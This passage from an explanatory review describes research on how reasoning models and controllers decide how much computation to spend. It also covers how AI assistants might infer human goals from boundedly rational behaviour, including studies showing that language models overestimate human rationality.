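| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 |
| Moving a robot arm | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 |
| Crossing a maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 |
| Moving around obstacles | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 |

The controller was faster than every fixed policy, though only slightly in two of the tasks. When the researchers removed the warning signal, the time for pushing boxes rose from 24.3 to 73.9. A wrong reaction can do serious harm in this task, because a box in the wrong corner can make it impossible to finish. The controller had learned when to plan but not how far ahead. When planning took more time, it planned less often but used the same mixture of short and long plans.

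In another experiment, on three of the tasks, the networks kept learning from the planner's actions. As the networks improved, the controller planned less and less, until it only reacted. This resembles the growth of habit in Keramati's model, where practice makes further planning worthless. But the planner had a perfect model of each task, and nothing else moved while it planned. An agent with a faulty model, or in a changing world, would gain less from planning.

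### Reasoning models and overthinking

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, can therefore put more computation into a hard question by writing more. Developers usually train such models on problems with answers that a program can check, and the training makes whatever led to a correct answer more likely. The computation a trained model uses to answer a question is called test-time compute.

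More test-time compute often improves answers to hard questions, but rewarding a model only for correctness does little to discourage long reasoning on easy ones. *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines overthinking as continuing to reason when the expected benefit no longer justifies the extra tokens, and underthinking as stopping while more reasoning would still be worthwhile. These definitions apply the idea of the value of computation to tokens. Overthinking can also lower accuracy, because models sometimes abandon a correct answer as they keep reasoning.

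How much reasoning a question needs is hard to judge from the question alone. A problem that is trivial for a strong model may take a weak one thousands of tokens, and either model may need few more once it has found a good approach. De Sabbata and colleagues (2024) note that some systems require the user to set a reasoning budget in advance.

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, instead trained models with a reward that subtracts a price for each token:

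reward = log P(answer | question, reasoning) − log P(answer | question) − γ × tokens

P is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and γ is the penalty for each token of reasoning. The first two terms measure how much the reasoning helped. If γ is 0.01 and 100 tokens of reasoning raise the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 90%, the benefit is log 9, or about 2.2, and the reward is 2.2 − 1 = 1.2. If the same amount of reasoning raises the probability from 80% to 95%, the benefit is only 0.17 and the reward is −0.83. Reasoning is worthwhile in that case only if it takes at most 17 tokens.

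For each question, the model wrote four chains of reasoning. The researchers kept those with a reward above the average for that question, trained the model on them, and repeated this several times. They compared this method with an earlier one, STaR, which keeps any chain that leads to the correct answer. On questions about science, common sense, arithmetic and logic, a small Llama model wrote 171 tokens on average, compared with 223 under STaR, and answered 50.1% correctly, compared with 47.4%. A larger one wrote 146 tokens, compared with 215, and answered 63.5% correctly, compared with 61.9%. The reductions in length, 23% and 32%, exceed the margins of error, but the differences in accuracy do not.

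The researchers called a question easy if a model could answer it without reasoning. The trained models wrote up to half as much on easy questions as on hard ones, so they had not simply learned to write less about everything. Training has given them a habit of reasoning at about the right length, and they never calculate the value of a computation while answering. A person can similarly learn to plan more or less without working out how useful planning is.

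### Choosing a level of effort

A model can also choose how much to reason before it starts. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a small model to begin each response with a word that selects minimal, brief or extended reasoning. A correct answer earned a reward that depended on the choice and on the number of tokens that followed:

| Mode | 0 tokens | 256 tokens | 800 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
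|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.14 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Brief | 1.20 | 1.18 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Extended | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Minimal reasoning gives the highest reward up to about 800 tokens, brief reasoning from there to about 3,000, and extended reasoning beyond that. In the two shorter modes, each token reduces the reward by a small percentage. A wrong answer gets no reward, whatever its length. If each token instead subtracted a fixed amount, a wrong answer would score worse the longer it was, so a model would also have a reason to give up early on a problem it could not solve.

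With this reward alone, a model that does slightly better in one mode early in training uses that mode more, gets more practice with it, and may soon stop using the others. The researchers prevented this by making the model try every mode at first and by adding a correction that favoured the modes it used less. They also marked an answer wrong if it came after 1,024 tokens in the minimal mode or 3,000 in the brief one, so that the model couldn't choose a short mode and then reason at length.

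On 500 competition mathematics problems, the mean length fell 41%, from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens, while accuracy fell slightly, from 0.796 to 0.782. The model mostly used minimal reasoning for the easiest problems and extended reasoning for the hardest, although it was never given their difficulty ratings. It used 76% fewer tokens on simple word problems from another test, but only 12% fewer on a harder contest where nearly every problem needed long reasoning.

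Adapting to each problem produced only part of the saving. Kassenaar and colleagues also trained models to use a single mode throughout. By interpolating between these models' results, they estimated that a model with a fixed level of effort would need about 3,570 tokens to match the adaptive model's accuracy, 27% more than the adaptive model used. Training the model to be briefer would therefore account for about 1,230 of the 1,985 tokens saved, and matching effort to the problem for the other 760.

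An earlier version with two modes failed completely, as the model soon used one mode for everything. The researchers had trained it on arithmetic puzzles where correct solutions took only about 300 tokens and reasoning for longer did not help with the ones it failed, so training never rewarded a longer attempt. The successful result comes from one small model trained on mathematics, and the length limits would need resetting for other kinds of task.

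### Changing method as a problem grows

Both of these training methods explicitly reward short reasoning. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) tested whether models adapt their reasoning without such a reward.

Their task is like finding which two of several switches control a lamp. The solver knows the rule, for example that the lamp lights only when both of its switches are on, and has a record of each trial showing every switch's position and whether the lamp was lit. One method is to check each pair of switches against all the trials. The solver has to keep only one pair in mind at a time, but the number of pairs grows from three with three switches to 120 with 16. The other method is to go through the trials and eliminate pairs that do not fit. If the lamp is lit in a trial where eight of the 16 switches are on, the solver can rule out the other eight, which leaves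 28 pairs.

The researchers gave 3,000 such puzzles, with between 3 and 16 variables, to DeepSeek's R1 and V3 and to two versions of Qwen3-Next. The models mostly checked pairs when there were few variables and used elimination more as the number grew.

The pattern was weaker when the rule was "exactly one of the two switches is on". Under this rule, a trial with several switches on and several off cannot rule out any single switch, so the solver has to keep a long list of possible pairs. The Qwen models almost always went on checking pairs, and the DeepSeek models shifted only partly towards elimination. Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality can emerge without any reward for saving effort.

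The statistical evidence is modest. The study's best model predicts the choice of method from the number of pairs, the number of trials and their interaction. Its pseudo-R² is 0.160, where 0 means that these factors do not help predict the method and 1 means perfect prediction. The number of pairs alone gives 0.147. Larger puzzles therefore make elimination more likely, but most of the variation has other causes. Some of it may be measurement error, since another language model classified the methods and agreed with human labels in 86 of 100 test cases.

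A simpler explanation for the change of method may be that elimination is more accurate on large puzzles. A model that checks 120 pairs one by one has many chances to make a mistake, so training that rewards only correct answers could favour elimination. Hu and colleagues accept that models may write more on harder puzzles because they have trouble keeping track of many facts, not because they are allocating effort.

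### One budget for a whole exam

The puzzles came one at a time, so tokens spent on one did not reduce the number available for the next. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead gave models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions with a single token budget for the whole exam. The models could see every question and its point value from the start, and could answer in any order or skip questions.

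A good exam-taker starts with the questions that offer the most points for the effort. A 12-point question that takes 2,000 tokens yields 6 points per thousand tokens, while a 10-point question that takes 10,000 tokens yields only 1. The renter who had to divide 25 minutes between choosing a flat and choosing a removal firm faced the same problem.

The researchers tested two smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, three Qwen3 models, and preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. They used rank correlations to measure how the number of tokens a model used on an exam question varied with the question's position, difficulty and point value. A rank correlation of 1 means that two quantities always rise together, −1 means that one always falls as the other rises, and 0 means that there is no overall tendency either way.

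| Correlation between | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort and place in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Effort and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Effort and points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Order of work and place in the exam | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Order of work and points | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.07 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given, spent most of their tokens on the early ones, and almost entirely ignored the points. In the longest exams, the five smaller models spent no tokens on 51% of the questions on average, and the two DeepSeek-V4 models skipped 69% and 61%. In one set of ten-question exams, 32% of the tokens went to questions that the same model had failed to solve when given each one alone with a budget of 40,960 tokens.

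This lowered their scores. In exams where the easiest questions carried the most points, the DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 points lower on average when the hardest questions came first than when the easiest came first. In the 20-question exams, all seven models would have done better, by an average of 5 points, if each question had had a separate, equal budget. Part of that gap may instead arise because a model that is given one question at a time cannot confuse it with the others.

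When asked to plan their budget, the models spread their effort across more questions but did not prioritize better. In the longest exams, the five smaller models did substantial work on 54% of the questions, up from 40%, but they still largely followed the order of the exam, and the correlation between effort and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08. On a test of code reasoning, four of the models followed the given order almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99.

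The two studies are compatible because they test different abilities. In the switch puzzles, a model can adapt to what it finds as it works, and a better method leads to more correct answers. In the exam, it has to compare questions before it has worked on them and leave one unfinished because another is worth more. Ordinary training gives little practice at this if each problem has its own token budget. A model trained that way can learn how much reasoning a question needs without learning to consider what the same tokens could achieve on other questions. The correlation between effort and difficulty fits this account, since it is highest in short exams, where a model has room to keep working on a hard question, and weakens in long ones, where it most needs to choose between questions.

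The studies also used different models and tasks, which could explain part of the contrast. Fan and colleagues tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the strongest current models may divide a budget better than those they tested.

Training can teach a system to take into account that reasoning tokens used at one step are unavailable for later ones. In *PORA*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small controller for agents that take many steps to finish a task. In most of their settings with tools, an agent has 8,192 reasoning tokens for up to 20 steps, and the controller allows it either 128 or 1,024 at each step. If the agent uses all 20 steps, at most six can have the long allowance. To find out when the long allowance is worthwhile, the researchers restored the same moment in a task twice, granted a short allowance once and a long one once, and let the agent finish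 both times. They trained the controller to predict the difference in the results, and to require a larger predicted benefit before granting the long allowance when the remaining budget was tight.

The controller solved 73.8% of a set of 126 programming problems, one more problem than always granting the long allowance, which solved 73.0%. It used about half as many tokens. On two of three memory tests, the controller beat both fixed allowances. On the third, it scored 81.3%, compared with 83.9% for always granting the long allowance. When the researchers shuffled the training results so that they no longer matched the moments they came from, success on the programming problems fell by 7.9 points, so the controller had learned something about when reasoning helps and did not just grant fewer tokens.

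### Whether a separate controller helps

A controller uses resources too. Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose judging a system by a total that includes them:

average of (loss + α × cost of the chosen mode) + β × overhead of the controller

Loss measures how bad the system's answers are, and α and β set how heavily each kind of resource use counts. A system that always reasons in the same way has no overhead, so a controller has to save more computation than it uses. Suppose half of all questions need 500 tokens and the other half need 5,000. Giving every question 5,000 wastes an average of 2,250 tokens per question, so a perfect controller is worthwhile if it uses fewer than that. If every question needs 5,000 tokens, even a perfect controller increases the total number of tokens used.

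Wen and colleagues' MetaCtrl is a fairly small model that reads another model's reasoning at the ends of paragraphs. It can let the reasoning continue, or prompt the other model to give a more concise version, skip unnecessary steps, or finish. The researchers trained only MetaCtrl. During training, an attempt with a wrong answer scored −1, and a correct one scored 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.5 for being shorter than other correct attempts at the same problem.

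| Main model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with MetaCtrl | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.3% | 59.0% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 70.5% | 50% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.0% | 74.1% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.3% | 62.1% | 46% |

These are averages over mathematics and science tests. The controller was trained only with the first model, so it seems to have learned something general about when to stop reasoning. It let the reasoning continue more often on hard problems than on easy ones. The lengths exclude the controller's own tokens, but Wen and colleagues report that the whole system also answered faster when both versions had the same amount of memory.

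General ability does not make a model a good controller. When GPT-5.6 Luna replaced MetaCtrl, reasoning became 54% to 78% shorter, but accuracy fell on four of five tests. On a contest with 30 problems, accuracy fell from 50% to 30%. The training reward also needs careful setting. Doubling the bonus for brevity lowered MetaCtrl's accuracy on the same contest from 56.7% to 30.7%. Only one of the five settings the researchers tried improved accuracy on all five tests.

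A controller can also direct a whole project. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) presents the Meta-Reasoning Agent, in which several copies of a language model work on parts of a problem while a controller, run by the same model, directs them. After each round, the controller updates a short summary of progress, lists possible next steps, and judges which are worth their share of the remaining budget. It then sends out instructions with any earlier work that seems useful. In the simpler system used for comparison, a model makes each of these decisions in a single call, given the full history.

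The researchers tested both systems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on mathematical proofs, visual puzzles, long chains of reasoning and the reconstruction of computer programs. At the largest budgets, the Meta-Reasoning Agent scored higher in all 12 comparisons. The average gain on each kind of task was about 4 points, though five of the 12 gains were below 2 points. Its controller also judged the work more accurately than the workers did. For proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the workers' confidence ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one 55% of the time, close to chance, compared with 88% for the controller's verdicts.

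The two systems could do different amounts of work under the same budget, because the budget only capped the number of model calls and either system could stop early. On program reconstruction with GPT-5.5, the simpler system used only about 18% of its 1,200 calls and scored 63.7%, while the Meta-Reasoning Agent used nearly all of its calls and scored 71.5%. Part of the gain may therefore come from making more calls. But more calls were not enough by themselves, since the simpler system with Opus 4.8 doubled its calls as its budget grew and its score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3%.

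With small budgets, the overhead can outweigh the benefit. On the same task with Opus 4.8, the Meta-Reasoning Agent scored 56.6% with 400 calls, six points below the simpler system, and 67.2% with 1,200 calls, two points above it. It also did worse on chess problems at the largest budgets. In the runs the researchers examined, extra checking sometimes led it to abandon a correct answer.

Chuprov and colleagues disagree with people who argue that controllers will matter less as computing gets cheaper. They say that a system that monitors its own uncertainty should be more reliable at any scale, and that wasted computing still affects the price of AI, who can use it, and the environment. Dahal's results suggest another reason controllers could still matter. Cheaper tokens make longer projects affordable, and the Meta-Reasoning Agent did best on long projects, where there was more earlier work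 to build on and more ways to waste the next call.

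## Inferring what people want when they do not plan optimally

An AI system that decides how much to reason also needs to know its goal. If it is meant to help a person, it has to work out what she wants, often by watching what she does. Its conclusions depend on how it assumes people choose.

Suppose an assistant on the renter's phone records where she goes on Saturdays. The pool near her flat has closed, but she can reach another in three steps, by crossing a footbridge, taking a tram and changing to a bus. Swimming there is worth 10 to her after allowing for the journey, and the café round the corner is worth 3. She thinks only two steps ahead, so she finds no way to swim and goes to the café.

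Suppose the assistant starts out thinking it equally likely that swimming is worth 10 to her and that it is worth nothing. If it assumes that she plans optimally, it concludes that she does not want to swim, because a perfect planner who wanted to swim would have taken the tram. It may then stop suggesting pools. If it assumes that she plans two steps ahead, her trip to the café is no evidence either way. If it allows a 60% chance that she plans two steps ahead and a 40% chance that she plans perfectly, the probability that she wants to swim falls only from 50% to 0.6/(0.6 + 1), or 37.5%, so the assistant still has a good reason to show her the route.

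### Why random noise is not enough

Computer scientists call this kind of problem inverse reinforcement learning. Instead of finding the best actions for given rewards, a program finds rewards that would explain the actions. The standard approach allows for mistakes by using a noisy-choice model, which goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959:

P(a) = exp(β · Q(a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(a′))

Q(a) is the value of action a, and the sum covers every action available to the person. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best action. Each extra point of value multiplies an action's relative probability by e^β. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) still uses an exponential rule of this kind to recognise goals.

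Suppose the assistant uses this model with β = 0.1, which allows for a lot of noise. The renter then goes to the café 33% of the time if she wants to swim and 57% of the time if she doesn't. After one trip to the café, the probability that she wants to swim is 37%, about the same as before. After ten trips in a row, it is only 0.4%, because the noisy-choice model treats mistakes as independent, which makes ten in a row unlikely. But someone who always plans two steps ahead makes the same mistake every week, so an assistant that allows for this still puts the probability at 37.5% after ten trips.

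Changing β does not solve the problem, because the better option is more likely whenever β is above zero. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) identifies another fault in the noisy-choice model, which is that the probability of an action depends on its value but not on how hard that value is to find. Suppose the city replaces the tram and bus with a single tram that takes just as long. Swimming is worth the same as before, so the model predicts no change. But the renter starts swimming, because the pool is now only two steps away and its value is easier to find by planning.

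### Inferring goals and limits together

Evans and his collaborators wrote a program that uses a person's actions to calculate how likely many different combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases are. The person may be wrong about whether a shop is open, for example, or may give in to temptation. To represent temptation, the program divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience.

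Suppose k is 1, doughnuts are worth 6 and a vegetarian meal is worth 10. At the start of a walk, the doughnut shop is three steps away and the vegetarian café five, so the doughnuts count for 6/4 = 1.5 and the meal for 10/6 = 1.7, and the walker sets out for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnuts count for 6 and the meal, still two steps away, for 10/3 = 3.3, so she stops for doughnuts. A walker who foresees this may take a longer route to avoid the shop, and the detour is evidence that she prefers the café.

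In one test, a character ate at a doughnut chain twice and made a detour to the vegetarian café once. The program gave a 59% probability that the character preferred the café, and 54% of the 50 people shown the same choices thought so too. A version of the program that did not account for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. The people were almost evenly split, so the result mainly shows that they did not simply count choices. Because the character was fictional, the test could not show whether either inference was correct.

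*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models planners that search part of the way to a goal, act on what they have found, and then plan again. The length of each search varies at random. The paper's program keeps many guesses about the goal and the current plan, extends them as it sees new actions, and discards those that fit the actions badly.

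The program can therefore recognise a goal from a failed plan. In one maze, where each key opens only one door, an agent wants a blue gem. It needs two more keys to reach the gem, but it uses its first key to get closer and gets stuck. The program still identifies the blue gem as the goal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the program on four tasks. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after seeing half of the actions:

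| Task | Possible goals | Partial search | Noisy choice | Noisy choice with advance information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | 3 | 56% | 42% | 44% |
| Collecting keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 60% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 84% | 49% | 80% |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The ordinary noisy-choice method did badly partly because it had to work out good behaviour for every goal in advance, which it could not finish doing in the larger tasks. The version in the last column was given the situations that would come up, so it could focus on those. It did nearly as well as partial search on one task and better on another. Most of the behaviour also came from simulated agents that planned just as the partial-search program assumed. With routes from five people, that program ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem task and 73% in the block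 task, after seeing three-quarters of the actions.

The program's guesses also resembled those of eight people who watched ten routes through the gem maze. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the noisy-choice method. When an agent turned back to fetch a key it had missed, both people and the program revised their guesses about the agent's goal. The noisy-choice method was slower to do so because it treats turning back as a likely accident.

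Jacob and colleagues infer both the goals and the hidden computing budget of each person or group. They assume that people use anytime algorithms, so a single long run of the algorithm shows what a person would have done with any smaller budget, and testing every budget takes little extra computation.

They simulated agents that looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits. Their method predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for the noisy-choice model, and recovered the budgets almost perfectly. These were ideal conditions, because the agents followed the method's assumptions. With real people, the gains were small. In chess, the method predicted 44.2% of moves when it fitted a budget to each level of skill, compared with 43.8% for a rival method that adjusted how far players relied on their first instincts. But the inferred budgets made sense, as they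 rose with the players' ratings and with the time allowed.

Later work has extended these methods. Zhi-Xuan's program picks from a fixed list of goals, but the robot system in *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes goals as short programs, so it doesn't need a list. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) lets planning depth vary with the situation.

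Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, build on the idea that people plan with a simplified picture of the world to infer what people overlook. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and tried to recover the biases from the drivers' routes. They recovered a tendency to ignore traffic cones better than a tendency to ignore parked cars. Hitting a parked car was so harmful that the simulated drivers usually paid attention to parked cars despite the bias, and the bias therefore had little effect on their behaviour.

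What an observer can learn also depends on the task. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) simulated people with different planning depths and memories and found that no single environment was best for every kind of inference. For example, if everything the renter wants is one step away, an observer cannot tell from her choices how far ahead she plans.

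### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

All these programs model only certain kinds of limit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without such restrictions. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is what she wants and p is her planner, which turns any set of wants into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to recover both p and R. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching her for longer cannot help.

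Whatever we suppose that a person wants, some planner would make her behave as she does. Four explanations fit the renter's trips to the café:

| How she chooses | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Takes the best option within two steps | Likes the café, and likes swimming more |
| Plans perfectly | Likes the café, and doesn't care about swimming |
| Goes to the café whatever she wants | Nothing in particular |
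| Takes the worst option within two steps | Dislikes the café, and dislikes swimming more |

An assistant that accepted the last explanation would try to keep her away from both.

Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out. Every pair must contain enough information to produce the person's behaviour, so none can be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. A planner that produces this behaviour whatever she wants contains almost nothing else, which makes this absurd explanation one of the simplest. Reversing both the wants and the planner, as in the last row, adds only two minus signs, so a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite.

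The proof holds for any programming language in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a full account of human bias would need a lot of detail, such as why anchoring seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

### What knowledge of the mind can add

People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone, and that a machine needs such assumptions too.

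Psychology could supply some of them. Experiments on planning depth make it reasonable to suppose that the renter looks a few steps ahead. Resource-rational analysis gives a reason to reject the last row of the table, because finding the worst option takes as much effort as finding the best, and a mind that chose the worst would defeat its own goals. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related method, which assumes that gathering information takes effort and uses people's choices to infer both how much effort it takes them and what they prefer.

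Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that resource rationality can solve the problem of inferring what people want. They expect it to be extremely hard to apply in practice, and they object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's when the two are not the same.

The psychological evidence also depends on assumptions about goals. Researchers who measured planning usually gave people points or money and assumed they wanted more. Even with that assumption, Krueger and colleagues could not tell whether people were sensibly saving effort or looking at too little information. An assistant that did not know the goal would face the same difficulty.

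Facts about the mind also cannot settle which choices are mistakes. The walker prefers the vegetarian café when she sets out, but doughnuts when she reaches the shop. Evans's program takes her real preference to be the one she would have if delay made no difference. This is a judgement about what matters to her, though many people would agree with it. The assistant could ask her, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

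### What language models expect of people

Language models learn about people from text, without anyone specifying how people choose. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, tested what models available in 2024 had learned by asking them to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems about gambles. For example, a person might choose between a 60% chance of $10 and a certain $5. The gamble is worth $6 on average, but a cautious person may prefer the $5.

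When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff. People's own choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule. The smallest model tested, Llama-3-8B, was closer to people, at 0.57. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models followed the rule less closely but still predicted people's choices poorly.

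In another task, models and people ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that someone liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97. Liu and colleagues explain that people also expect others to be more rational than they really are. This weakens tests that compare a program's answers with human judgement, as Evans's and Zhi-Xuan's did, because a program and a person can agree about what someone wants and both be wrong.

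Somewhat newer models make the same assumption in a game called the beauty contest. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to some fraction of the average, such as two-thirds, wins. Players who reasoned perfectly and expected everyone else to do the same would all pick 0. But if the other players average 33, the best choice is about 22, and someone who picks 5 is likely to lose.

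*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people in this game. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Brighter Side of News' *AI models tested in a classic economics game reveal major differences*. The models expected both first-year students and experienced scientists to play more logically than they did, and often lost by playing "too smart", according to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports that differences between models and people in such games have persisted across model generations and prompting styles.

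More reasoning may not help. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models' own choices came closer to expected-utility theory when they reasoned first. Instructions can change how models imitate people, but they can also make models more biased than people are. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 models reproduced several human biases. When explicitly told to be biased, they also showed a bias in an investment decision where people had shown none. All these studies appeared before the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't show whether those models still overestimate how rational people are.
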